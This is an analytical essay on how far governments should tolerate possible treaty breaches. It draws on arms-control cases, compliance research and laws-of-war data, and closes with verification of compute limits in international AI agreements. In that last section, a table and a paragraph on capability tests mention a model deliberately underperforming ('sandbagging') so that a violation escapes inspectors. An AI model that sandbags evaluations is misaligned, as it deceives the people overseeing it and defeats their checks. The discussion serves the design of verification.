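A government that knows what others will excuse can plan its cheating accordingly. If it stays within their tolerance band, it can keep an advantage no larger than the width of the band, as in the arms-race model. That limit doesn't apply to a larger breach that others mistake for an accident or a dispute about wording.

Private inquiry also becomes a weaker test once cheats learn which excuses work. In the earlier example, an alarm with a convincing explanation had an 11 percent chance of being a real violation, because cheats could produce such an explanation only one time in ten. If they succeed half the time, the chance rises to 37 percent.

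Senator Malcolm Wallop thought democracies were especially easy to fool in this way. His 1983 article, which the national security adviser passed to President Reagan, is in the Reagan Library's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983) and builds on Iklé's question of what happens after a violation is detected. Wallop argued that a politician who announces a violation must persuade the public with evidence that may look thin, admit that an agreement he supported has failed, and propose an expensive remedy. There is always some negotiation under way that an accusation might upset, and each ally can cite the others' hesitation as a reason for its own. Wallop repeats Iklé's example of Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, who admitted that fear of losing an election had kept him from saying that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles.

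Wallop opposed SALT II, and his suspicions weren't always sound. Like other critics of the test ban, he distrusted the site correction for Soviet nuclear tests, but later measurements supported the correction.

In December 1985, Reagan conceded to Congress that some Soviet violations had little military significance but warned that they could become precedents for more threatening ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires*.

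Three Soviet and Russian cases can be used to test the argument against leniency. They are well known because they went badly, so they can show how tolerance fails but not how often it does.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In 1983 an American satellite found a 30-storey radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia (Los Angeles Times, *These Words Pack Meaning*). The ABM Treaty let each side build new early-warning radars only along its borders, facing outward, so that neither could use them to guide interceptor missiles over its own territory. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood about 750 km from the nearest border and faced across 4,000 km of Soviet land, including missile fields (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation*, 1989). Radars this large take years to build, so a state planning a nationwide missile defence would have to start with them.

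The Soviets said that the radar would track objects in space, a purpose the treaty permitted. According to the CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985), they also said in the consultative commission that stopping construction was "out of the question" and that nobody could find a violation before the radar began to work. By that reasoning, a state could build any forbidden radar and face no charge until it began operating. At a review of the treaty in September 1988, the USSR delegation (1988) still described the station as one "which does not yet exist".

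The space-tracking story was false, but the worst American suspicion was probably wrong too. *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), by the arms control analyst Michael Krepon, draws on a book by two former Soviet experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov. They wrote that the military needed an early-warning radar to cover the north-east. A legal site such as Norilsk, in the Arctic, had severe weather and no infrastructure for construction. The defence minister and the General Staff deliberately broke the treaty by choosing an inland site, mostly to save money, and gave space tracking as the public reason.

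The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation to parliament in October 1989. He implied that the military had misled civilian leaders, who needed years to learn the truth, but this can't explain the whole delay. Katayev (1986), an official on the Communist Party's central staff, wrote in an internal note in December 1986 that the radar did contradict the treaty because its antenna faced inland. Eleven months later, Shevardnadze himself signed a paper on how to handle the American charge, *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues, 1987). It proposed trading a halt at Krasnoyarsk for a halt at an American radar in Britain. As a last resort, it proposed that Moscow dismantle its equipment if Washington promised not to leave the treaty for ten years.

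Moscow complained in return about the British radar and another in Greenland, which were ambiguous breaches. The United States said it was only modernising radars that already stood there. Shevardnadze maintained the charge even while admitting the Soviet Union's own violation.

The United States tolerated the radar at Krasnoyarsk only in the sense that it continued to observe the ABM Treaty. It demanded the radar's demolition for more than five years, and in its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) it announced that it could conclude no new strategic arms treaty while the radar stood. About twenty senators wanted Reagan to declare a material breach, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*. Some officials argued that if he could not do so over this radar, later administrations would never act on lesser violations. Reagan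 did not declare a breach but kept the option to do so later.

The Soviets stopped construction in October 1988 and agreed to full dismantling in September 1989. Krepon attributes the change to Gorbachev's wish for a treaty reducing strategic forces. In this case the United States was withholding something Moscow wanted, which was not true when the United States barred inspections under New START.

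Six years of waiting did the United States little military harm, since the Soviets never finished the radar. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar*, the negotiators wrote the treaty so that cheating would become visible long before it mattered militarily. The political harm was greater. Graybeal and Krepon (1988), in *Improving the Utility and Effectiveness of the Standing Consultative Commission*, say that unresolved disputes such as this one contributed to Reagan's decision in May 1986 to stop observing the SALT limits. The radar also helped Americans who wanted a missile defence of their own. It damaged the commission's other work too, because American negotiators told the Soviets that such a blatant violation justified suspicion of conduct they might otherwise have considered merely ambiguous.

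### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. A military microbiology laboratory stood in the affected part of the city. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons, but lets states keep small amounts of dangerous microbes for vaccines and other peaceful purposes.

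The outbreak itself was an accident. Ken Alibek, who helped to run the Soviet programme and later moved to the United States, wrote that a worker had removed a clogged filter and that the next shift had started the machinery without it. But the laboratory was handling the anthrax spores for a secret weapons programme, and whether the leak was intentional mattered much less than that.

In March 1980, American officials asked Moscow about the outbreak, and the Soviets blamed meat from infected animals. The excuse was believable because livestock in the region do catch anthrax and people can get an intestinal form of the disease from contaminated meat. The convention provided for no inspectors or standing commission, so the United States could not check the claim. In 1988 Soviet doctors repeated the account to American scientists, some of whom found it plausible.

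President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992, thirteen years after the outbreak, that the military had caused it. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then worked out where the victims had been that April. Most had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory on a single day, and animals had died in villages farther along the same line, a pattern that bad meat would not have produced.

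Even early proof of a leak might not have established a violation. Meselson's team estimated that the escaping cloud could have contained less than a gram of spores, an amount a laboratory might hold for permitted research. Inspectors would have had to look for production equipment.

During those thirteen years the Soviet programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people, while the United States had none, having given up its own in 1969. The harm is hard to measure because the Soviets never used the weapons in war. The United States did accuse the Soviet Union publicly. But it also claimed that Soviet allies were spraying toxins over villages in South-East Asia, and Meselson and other scientists concluded that the yellow spots offered as evidence were bee droppings. That weak claim made it easier to dismiss the well-founded accusation about the Soviet programme.

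### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. However, a state could test a missile over longer distances from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to deploy the missile only on ships or aircraft.

Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, described in November 2018 how Russia had exploited this. Russia first flew a missile called the 9M729 well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, then flew it less than 500 km from a mobile one. Either test could look legal to someone who did not know that both used the same missile, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

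The United States raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and announced in July 2014 that it had found a violation. For years Russian officials said they did not know which missile the Americans meant. American officials named it in public only in late 2017. Russia then acknowledged that the 9M729 existed but said that it could fly no farther than 480 km. Russia has never admitted a breach. Its officials called the issue "technical" rather than substantive, according to Krepon. They also accused the United States of its own violations, including missile-defence launchers in Romania that Moscow said could fire cruise missiles. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August.

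American officials said that Russia had begun deploying the missile by early 2017. The United States still had no ground-launched missile of that range, although it could reach the same targets from ships and aircraft. Leaving the treaty in 2014 would have let the United States build one, but it would also have let Russia build as many as it wanted. So staying in the treaty probably hurt the United States less than one would expect from Russia's head start.

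Krepon suggests that the Russian General Staff wanted to recover what Gorbachev had conceded in 1987, and that the American withdrawal let Moscow share the blame for the treaty's end with Washington, though he calls this speculative. If he is right, neither a clearer text nor more consultation would have helped much.

The same treaty had survived earlier breaches without trouble. In December 1988, six months after it took effect, an American government document in the Reagan Library (1988) noted that the Soviets had corrected the INF violations raised with them or were doing so, and contrasted this with the Krasnoyarsk radar.

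### Managing breaches or punishing them

Political scientists and lawyers disagree about how typical such cases are. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that governments often break agreements without deciding to. The text may be ambiguous, a state may lack the money or staff to comply, or compliance may take longer than planned. They think that a treaty needs only an "acceptable" overall level of compliance, judged by the interests it protects, and that other parties should respond to a lapse with consultation, technical help and more openness. In a passage that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) quote, Chayes and Chayes warn that a long cycle of retaliation may do far more damage than overlooking a minor or "technical" violation.

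They do not claim to have proved that states generally comply, and doubt that anyone could. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to combine these into a rate of compliance. They instead assume a general tendency to comply and give several reasons for it. Officials have no time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every obligation, so they follow the rule. Anyone in a ministry who proposes an outright violation has a lot of persuading to do. Governments also shape treaties to suit their interests before they sign. However, good compliance does not mean that a treaty works. Members of the whaling convention kept fully to its quotas, but the whale population collapsed because the quotas were too high.

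Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accept that compliance is usually good and that punishment is rare, but they doubt that this shows punishment is unnecessary. If a school board cut orchestra rehearsals by three quarters and the orchestras made no more mistakes than before, rehearsals might be useless, or the orchestras might have switched to easier pieces. States similarly avoid treaties that they expect to see broken. The article therefore compares treaties by "depth", meaning how far they make states depart from what they would have done anyway.

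By this measure, the SALT agreements required little. The 1972 agreement froze land-based launchers at existing levels, and SALT II would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent. The later INF and START treaties required more and had no formal penalties, which seems to favour Chayes and Chayes. Downs and colleagues reply that these treaties reflected a change in the Soviet political system, so the reductions may have been a smaller sacrifice than they appeared. The later history of the INF Treaty supports them. Moscow kept to the treaty's central limit while its leaders wanted good relations with Washington and, according to the United States, broke it after they no longer did.

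### How deep an agreement punishment can support

Downs and colleagues use tariffs to show that deeper cooperation needs longer punishments to deter cheating. In their example, two countries each charge tariffs of 100 percent without an agreement, and both value next period's benefits at 95 percent of this period's. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs a punishment of two periods. Even a permanent return to high tariffs can support a cut of only 37.19 percent.

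This is because the gain from cheating grows faster than the treaty's benefit. The arms-race formula used earlier, 6x − x² − 6y, has the same property. Under that formula, each state adds three weapons a year without a treaty.

| Agreed cut in each state's yearly increase | Yearly benefit of the treaty to each state | Gain from one year of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 weapon | 5 | 1 |
| 2 weapons | 8 | 4 |
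| 3 weapons | 9 | 9 |

If both states discount the next year by 5 percent, the threat of a one-year open race easily deters cheating on the shallowest treaty, where a cheat would gain 1 point and lose 4.75. It narrowly fails on the deepest treaty, where a cheat would gain 9 points and lose 8.55. A two-year race would be enough to deter cheating there.

The formula also shows how much tolerance each treaty can withstand. Suppose B detects every breach and never raises a false alarm, but excuses some breaches as accidents. With a one-year penalty, the shallowest treaty still deters cheating if B excuses nearly four breaches in five. The deepest treaty, even with a two-year penalty, fails to deter it if B excuses more than about 46 percent. The exact figures depend on the formula, but the tendency is more general. A government can be more lenient about a treaty that requires little than about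 a demanding one, so experience with undemanding treaties is a poor guide to how lenient it can be about demanding ones.

Some evidence outside the models supports the link. In a set of multilateral environmental agreements, Downs found a correlation of 0.74 between the depth of cooperation and the extent of enforcement. This suggests that states add penalties when they ask more of each other, but not that the penalties produce compliance.

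The clearest example of deliberate violation in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom comes from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. The United States converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of almost 36,000 tons, although the limit was 33,000. A Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20 percent. The article also lists the battleship *Yamato*, which was 95 percent heavier than Japan had announced, but Japan began building it after the treaty had expired. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom doubt that dispute procedures could have stopped the violations, and they cite evidence that American leaders knew of some and did not respond.

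Their account of oil pollution is more useful to someone designing a treaty, and it partly supports both schools. From 1954 to 1978 an international agreement limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and tankers discharged between three and thirty times the legal amount. In 1978 governments began to require separate ballast tanks instead, and compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks made ships more expensive and reduced their cargo. Port inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks and could hold any ship without them in port, which cost the owner about $20,000 a day. Owners also couldn't claim that they had left out the tanks by accident, whereas a captain could blame an oil slick on a faulty valve.

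### Which cases fit which view

The compliance disputes of the 1970s, such as the one over the late dismantling of launchers, mostly fit Chayes and Chayes's account because they arose from difficult work or unsettled definitions.

The 9M729 case fits the argument of Downs and colleagues. Russia wanted a weapon that the treaty forbade, and the United States had no penalty that Russia feared. The treaty's exception for sea-based missiles gave Russia a way to disguise the weapon.

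Krasnoyarsk gives some support to both views. The difficulty of building in the Arctic is the sort of limited capacity Chayes and Chayes have in mind, and the Soviets might have asked for an exemption in the commission. But they lied about the site and gave up the radar only when it was holding up a treaty they wanted. Sverdlovsk supports neither view very well. The Soviet weapons programme was deliberate, so consultation was bound to fail, but punishment would have needed evidence that nobody outside the Soviet Union had.

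### Signs that separate accident from design

Governments usually look at repetition, military value, concealment and the speed of correction.

| Case | Repetition | Military value | Concealment | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late dismantling, 1976 | One backlog | Almost none | None; the Soviets admitted the delay | Within months |
| Krasnoyarsk | Construction continued for five years after its discovery | Potentially high | The radar was in plain view, but its purpose was disguised | Six years to agree to dismantle |
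| Sverdlovsk | One leak | High | Almost complete | Admitted after thirteen years |
| 9M729 | Repeated tests, then deployment | High | The purpose of the tests was disguised | None |

Repetition is the least reliable sign of deliberate violation. Biased measurements can make a country appear to violate a treaty repeatedly, as they did with Soviet nuclear tests, and a single incident can come from a large, permanent programme, as the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk did.

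A breach with no military value is probably a mistake, because a state has little reason to cheat for no benefit. A useful breach could still be an accident, so its usefulness is weak evidence of the motive. For example, the Americans thought the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk was for battle management, but the Soviets had put it there to avoid building in the Arctic.

Concealment does not always mean that a violation was deliberate, because governments also hide accidents out of embarrassment. The Soviets denied nearly every radioactive leak from their tests. Timing helps distinguish the two cases. A state may hide an accident afterward only because it is ashamed, but a state that arranged the disguise beforehand, as Russia apparently did with its two series of tests, expected to have something to hide.

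The speed of correction is probably the best of the four, because a cheat that corrects its breach gives up what it wanted, while an honest state gives up little. It is less useful when the cheat has already gained what it wanted from the breach. American officials wrote in 1985 that the Soviets could not reverse their tests of a forbidden new missile, the SS-25, because they could not unlearn what they had learned from them. An honest state may also be slow to correct a breach if it has to tear down something expensive.

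It therefore makes sense to ask first for a small, reversible step. Pausing construction at Krasnoyarsk would have been a much smaller concession for the Soviets than demolition, and they could have resumed building if they had proved that the radar was legal. They refused to pause in 1985. The refusal did not prove that the radar was illegal, but it was a better reason for suspicion than anything the satellite photographs showed about the radar's purpose.

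## Evidence on how states reciprocate

The models assume that states respond to what they see the other side do, and how much tolerance is wise depends on how strictly they respond. An accident is less dangerous than tit-for-tat implies if governments already overlook most small breaches, but tolerance is riskier if they respond to restraint with more pressure. Researchers have looked for evidence in news reports of friendly and hostile acts, the history of wartime atrocities and laboratory experiments.

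### Scoring friendly and hostile acts

Event data are lists of public acts by one government or army towards another, compiled from news reports. Researchers score each act on a scale from very hostile to very friendly and add up the scores for each week or month. They then test how well they can predict one side's score from its own earlier scores and the other side's.

In their 1990 book *Three-Way Street*, Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman found that the United States, the Soviet Union and China tended to respond to one another in kind, and that each also tended to continue its own previous policy.

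That inertia affects how long a quarrel lasts after an accident. Suppose, for illustration, that each state's weekly score is half its own score from the week before plus a fifth of the other's. If A accidentally commits one hostile act scored at −10, B's score falls to −2 the next week, and the quarrel has almost disappeared after ten weeks. If each state's score is instead half its own and half the other's, both fall to −5 and stay there. Inertia and reciprocity together keep the quarrel going, even though neither state fully matches the other.

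States may also bully, which is the opposite of reciprocating. A bully becomes more hostile when its opponent cooperates and more cooperative when its opponent is hostile. In *Reciprocity, Bullying, and International Cooperation*, Goldstein and Pevehouse (1997) looked for both patterns in machine-coded weekly scores from the Bosnian war of 1992 to 1995, and identified several patterns of response, including reciprocal ones. Overlooking a bully's breach would encourage another, so a government needs some idea of its rival's pattern before it decides how much to tolerate. But one war provides at most about 200 weekly observations, and a pattern found among these parties may not hold for others.

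Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues (2001), in *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97*, also considered triangular relations, in which a state's conduct towards one country depends on what another country does. If an outside power forces two enemies to accept a ceasefire, both their scores improve, and they may seem to be rewarding each other's restraint. Weekly totals can also hide who acted first, because if B answers an attack within two days, the attack and the reply usually fall in the same week.

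### Compliance with the laws of war

The political scientist James Morrow studied breaches of the laws of war, the treaties that restrict what armies may do, for example to prisoners and civilians. These treaties suit the study of accidental breaches because a soldier who shoots a prisoner against orders breaks his country's promise even though his government did not intend it.

Morrow's data cover all wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion to the Gulf War of 1991, according to New Rambler Review's *Gaming the Laws of War*. For each pair of opponents, he rated both sides' conduct on nine subjects, such as prisoners, civilians and chemical weapons. In *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, a draft of his later book, Morrow (2009) sorts the ratings into four levels by how serious and frequent the violations were. Of the 947 ratings based on evidence, 41 percent were full compliance,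 32 percent high, 21 percent low and 6 percent noncompliance.

The two sides usually behaved alike. They were at the same level in 54 percent of cases and within one level of each other in 93 percent. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because high levels are common. Given the shares above, about 32 percent of cases would match exactly and 74 percent would be within one level even if the two sides' conduct were unrelated. Their conduct is therefore related, but less closely than the 93 percent figure suggests.

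Morrow then estimated how one side's conduct depended on the other's, controlling for the subject, the type of government, relative power and the intensity of the war. Because each side's conduct may affect the other's, a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect. The main patterns held when he applied a standard correction, which replaces the opponent's actual conduct with a prediction from other factors.

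When both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, an opponent's shift from full compliance to noncompliance lowered a state's own compliance by about one level. The levels are not evenly spaced, so this drop cannot be expressed as a fraction of the opponent's. But the typical response was clearly smaller than the breach, and Morrow concludes that reciprocity under the laws of war "is not a tit-for-tat process". It looks more like the partial matching in the arms-race models.

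Replies also tended to stay within the same subject. Morrow tested whether unusually bad conduct on one subject went with unusually bad conduct by the opponent on another. Of 28 such correlations, five were significant at the 10 percent level, and chance alone would produce about three. Japan was one exception. It treated air raids on its territory as crimes, and on the day it announced its surrender in August 1945, officers at Fukuoka beheaded seventeen captured American airmen.

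The ratings are seriously limited as evidence on forgiveness because they can't show who started a cycle of violations, or whether a state overlooked several breaches before it replied. Nobody has a complete list of violations in chronological order, so Morrow gave each side one rating per subject for the whole war. A few ratings also rest on a single sentence in a source, and where Morrow had evidence about only one side, he gave the other a standard rating on most subjects. Dropping those cases did not change the pattern.

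### Soldiers' breaches as noise

If breaches by individual soldiers make it hard to see what a government intends, compliance should be worst where soldiers have the most opportunity to act on their own. Morrow found that compliance was best for chemical and biological weapons, which soldiers cannot use unless their commanders hand them out, and worst for the treatment of civilians, whom any armed soldier can kill. Aerial bombing and conduct at sea, where pilots and ship captains make the decisions, fell in between. The difference between the best and worst subjects was about one level, the largest effect in the analysis.

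Morrow infers that noise undermines enforcement by reciprocity, but his figures on how closely opponents matched each other give this only mixed support. The table shows the average gap in levels between the two sides, so a smaller number means closer matching.

| Cases included | Little scope for individual soldiers | Wide scope for individual soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 0.45 | 0.61 |
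| At least one side broke the rules | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Both sides broke the rules | 0.48 | 0.53 |

The first row fits his inference, but it includes pairs in which both sides complied fully. Those pairs count as a perfect match even if neither side was thinking about retaliation. Among pairs in which at least one side had broken the rules, the match was closer on the noisier subjects. Noise may therefore explain why there are more violations but not how states respond to them.

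The ranking of subjects also fits a theory that gives reciprocity no role. In *War Is Governance*, Benvenisti and Cohen argue that neither morality nor reciprocity explains the laws of war convincingly. They instead use a principal–agent model, in which one party relies on others whose conduct it cannot fully control. Poor compliance with the rules on prisoners and civilians could then reflect the difficulty of controlling soldiers, whatever the enemy does.

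A more direct test is whether states respond less strongly to violations that the other government did not order. Morrow found no significant difference between responses to state policy and to individual violations. If anything, responses to individual violations were stronger, although state policy produced most of the worst conduct. Sides whose violations were committed by individuals still had high compliance about two thirds of the time, while sides whose violations were state policy had low compliance or noncompliance nearly three fifths of the time.

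Morrow suggests a reason for this. Retaliation may not change the mind of a government that has decided to break the rules, but it can push other governments to discipline their soldiers. If so, retaliation can reduce accidental breaches that a government could prevent with more effort. It would not prevent a test explosion that turns out bigger than the best available prediction.

### Ratification and clear rules

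In one study, Morrow estimated that states' replies were between 28 and 162 percent stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty than when one or neither had. His 2007 article, *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, and his book, *Order within Anarchy*, also found that joint ratification strengthens reciprocity. All three works draw on the same body of data, so they don't independently confirm one another.

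Stronger replies to violations were associated with slightly better behaviour, presumably because they deterred better. On subjects that leave soldiers little scope to act on their own, both sides complied fully in 57 percent of cases when both had ratified the relevant treaty and in 37 percent when neither had. After a violation on these subjects, ratification made no further difference. On subjects that leave soldiers more scope, joint ratification was associated with better conduct even after violations had begun.

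The effect of joint ratification on reciprocity is less certain than the estimates suggest. In Morrow's simpler tables, opponents matched each other about as closely when neither had ratified as when both had, and least closely when only one had. Matching is distinctly closer under joint ratification only after adjusting for other differences between the cases, so the result depends on making the right adjustments.

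The evidence on ambiguous breaches is thinner. Morrow expected clear rules to strengthen reciprocity by helping each side tell deliberate violations, which call for a response, from inadvertent ones, which do not. One passage of the 2009 draft reports that legal clarity had little real effect, but another reports that states replied more strongly to clear violations. The detailed results partly reconcile the two passages, since clarity strengthened replies when the parties were not both bound by the treaty but made no difference when they were.

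Only ten cases under joint ratification involved violations that were clearly in legal dispute. Conduct on both sides was good in all ten, but that is too few cases to show how treaty partners treat ambiguity. The draft suggests that treaties reduce ambiguity. When violations occurred, they were clearly illegal in 84 percent of cases under joint ratification, compared with about 50 percent when neither side had ratified.

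### Restraint that looks like forgiveness

Morrow individually examined cases in which a state kept the rules while its enemy broke them frequently and seriously. Many of these states had little ability to respond in kind. North Korea, for example, had no real capacity to retaliate for the bombing of its cities during the Korean War. Deliberate patience with a persistent violator was rare. It appeared in seven cases, in all of which a state chose to keep treating enemy wounded humanely despite the other side's conduct.

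Morrow's estimates show that states' conduct worsens fairly steeply when the other side goes from a clean record to a few violations. If states applied a tolerance band to small breaches, their conduct would barely change at that point. But his second-best rating also covers occasional major violations, so the decline does not prove that states respond to trivial ones. A clean record may also mean only that few people were watching or that there was little fighting, either of which would improve both sides' ratings.

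### Individuals and representatives

In a laboratory, the experimenter can decide which breaches are accidents, which the other side in a war usually has to guess. *Coping with Noise in Social Dilemmas*, a manuscript on an experiment with 294 students in Amsterdam, used this control to compare people who acted for themselves with people who acted for a group. In each of 35 rounds, participants received ten coins and decided how many to give to a partner, for whom each coin was worth twice as much. They did not know that the partner was a computer program that gave them as many coins as it had received from them in the previous round.

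For half of the participants, the computer took three coins from a gift in every fourth round, alternating between the participant and the partner. Everyone in this half knew that errors could occur. The giver learned when the computer had changed a gift, but the recipient did not, so the recipient could not tell a reduced gift from a stingy one.

| Average gift in coins | Without errors | With errors |
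|---|---|---|
| Individuals, rounds 2–35 | 6.13 | 5.81 |
| Representatives, rounds 2–35 | 6.15 | 4.96 |
| Individuals, just after an error in the partner's gift | 6.07 | 5.39 |
| Representatives, just after an error in the partner's gift | 6.15 | 4.29 |

(In the columns without errors, the last two rows refer to the same rounds.)

Representatives cooperated as much as individuals when there were no errors, but less when errors occurred. The overall difference in how the two groups reacted to errors was only marginally significant (p = 0.058), so chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6 percent of the time if errors affected both equally. The evidence for this difference was weaker without adjusting for participants' earlier experience with such games. In the rounds just after an error in the partner's gift, the evidence was stronger (p = 0.017).

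The experimenters attribute the difference to distrust, because representatives rated the partner as less well-meaning and more competitive. But participants gave these ratings after the game, so a poor result may have caused some of the distrust.

Even the representatives forgave a great deal. If a participant had opened with six coins and then copied the partner exactly, the errors would have reduced the gifts to zero by round 16, and the average gift would have been about 1.6 coins. Both groups gave at least three times that average, so neither group played strict tit-for-tat.

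The comparison with diplomats is loose. The "group" was a team of fellow students whom the participant never met, and the stake was a chance to win a 15-euro book voucher. The partner could not explain an error or apologise for it. Citing earlier experiments, the experimenters suggest that representatives would be more generous if they did not have to fear punishment from their own side. This fits Graybeal's defence of private talks in the Standing Consultative Commission, although the same freedom would make it easier for officials to excuse real violations.

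### What the records leave out

News reports rarely establish intent. If a patrol boat fires on a foreign ship, a coder can record the shots but often not whether the captain mistook the ship for a smuggler's. An accident and a deliberate attack then receive the same score. A mild reply could mean that the other government accepted an apology or that it usually replies mildly.

Journalists can also fail to report replies. If they missed four in ten, a state that answered every hostile act would appear to forgive 40 percent of them.

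Accidents that governments settle privately distort the record in the other direction. Suppose half of 100 breaches are accidental. Governments settle 40 of the accidents in secret without retaliation. The other ten become public, and five bring retaliation. All 50 deliberate breaches become public, and 40 bring retaliation. The public record then contains 60 breaches and 45 retaliations, a rate of 75 percent, when the true rate is 45 percent. For example, a researcher working from newspapers in the 1970s would have found some of the radioactive leaks from Soviet tests but not the secret American protests about them.

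States also do not ratify agreements at random. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that they avoid treaties they expect to see broken. Morrow treats ratification by a democracy as a signal that it intends to comply, and democracies that had ratified behaved better than those that had not. Part of that difference could come from which democracies chose to ratify. The subject of the treaty matters too, because no treaty on aerial bombing has ever entered into force. Leaving out bombing, which democracies did more than other states, removed about a third of the extra violations by democracies that had not ratified.

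Finally, enemies at war have already lost most of what they could gain from good relations. A government at peace that overreacts to an accident may lose trade, a treaty or the peace itself, so it has reason to be more patient than the armies Morrow studied. It can also ask the other side for an explanation more easily than an army can during a campaign. Estimates from wars therefore probably overstate how readily governments at peace would retaliate for an accident, but none of these studies measures by how much.

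## Noisy compliance signals in agreements on AI

A government's patience should also depend on the quality of its evidence. Satellites can photograph a missile silo and seismometers can detect a nuclear test, but outsiders can see very little of the work of building an artificial intelligence (AI) system because it happens inside computer chips.

Developers train an AI model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust the model's internal numbers. They measure the computation, or "compute", in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes compute as one of the most promising things to verify, because the most advanced models, known as frontier models, require it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) points out that chips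 are also physical objects, which makes them easier to control than data or algorithms.

### What an agreement could limit

An agreement could limit the compute used in a training run, the abilities of the finished model, its release without safeguards, or the use of AI to do AI research. Evidence of compliance would be subject to different errors in each case.

| Limit on | What a partner could observe | Why an honest party might look guilty | Why a violation might go unnoticed |
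|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Chips, power use, declared runs | Inefficient training looks like a second, hidden run | The run takes place in a hidden data centre |
| Capabilities | Test results | The model is lucky on a short test | The model does worse on the test than it could |
| Release without safeguards | The public product | A flaw in the safeguards looks like their absence | Selected customers get a different version |
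| Automated AI research | Very little, apart from what staff reveal | Ordinary programming tools look like automated research | The work stays inside one company |

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* discusses an agreement between the United States and China. Each would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and accept monitoring of it. Failing to declare such a run would be the breach, so the governments would not have to argue about whether a particular run was dangerous.

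Limits on AI capabilities depend on tests. Suppose an agreement forbids models that can solve more than half of a certain kind of hacking problem, and inspectors set 100 problems. A model with a true success rate of 45 percent will solve more than 50 of them about 13 percent of the time, and a model with a true rate of 55 percent will pass about 18 percent of the time. A test of 1,000 problems would nearly eliminate both errors. The larger test would not help if the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability, or if the model underperformed on purpose. Harack and colleagues list such "sandbagging" among the open-ended challenges of testing models.

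Automated research is the hardest to observe. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a violator who used AI only inside one organisation, for example to do AI research, could delay any visible effect on the economy or science. Regulators may not see much more. In *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, a technology analyst told The Indian Express that China's binding rules apply when a company offers an AI service to the public. They would probably not reach a model kept for a company's own researchers. Some American executives propose giving an outside evaluator an employee's access during training. Such an evaluator could see this work, but Chinese rules give nobody that role.

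### Six sources of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of checking compliance with rules on large training runs and on the large-scale use of models. They hope states will combine several, so that one method catches what another misses.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of what they run | Skilled attackers can defeat the features | Unsolved technical problems; states might have to replace existing chips |
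| Network taps | Devices sample the data that chips exchange | Taps farther from the chips see only part of the traffic | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and similar signs | Power use reveals computation only roughly | Can fit existing chips, but technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | A violator may use a few loyal people | Nearly ready |
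| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Employees may lie convincingly | Nearly ready |
| National intelligence | States spy on one another | Third parties can hardly check the findings | Already in use for other agreements |

The people-based methods work best when many people know what is going on. Developers publicly credited 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Baker and colleagues warn that the number of people involved could fall as AI systems do more of the work, although some might still be needed, for example to build and maintain data centres. Evidence about automated research would then get weaker as such research became more common.

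Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, with better chips would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

Harack and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet verify rules on computation in data centres, but that states probably could after five years of serious effort. States would have to install special-purpose monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides had inspected and trusted. The forecast deliberately assumes difficult conditions, such as rapid progress in algorithms and military use of the same chips. In November 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) still described the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing more research and testing.

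Baker and colleagues considered how often false alarms occur when comparing the methods. At the time, however, engineers had not yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies, and nobody could measure α or β for the unbuilt ones.

### Accounting for chip time

Analog sensors show the problem most clearly. Inspectors would count how many hours the chips were running and then check whether the declared work explains them:

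chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

A chip's utilisation is the share of its peak speed that it achieves on useful work. Baker and colleagues report that it ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the task, the hardware and the programming. About 50 percent is common in training.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, or 24 million chip-hours, and the inspectors assume a utilisation of 50 percent. If the developer achieves only 35 percent, the declared work explains 70 percent of the chip-hours. To the inspectors, the other 7.2 million look like time spent on a secret project.

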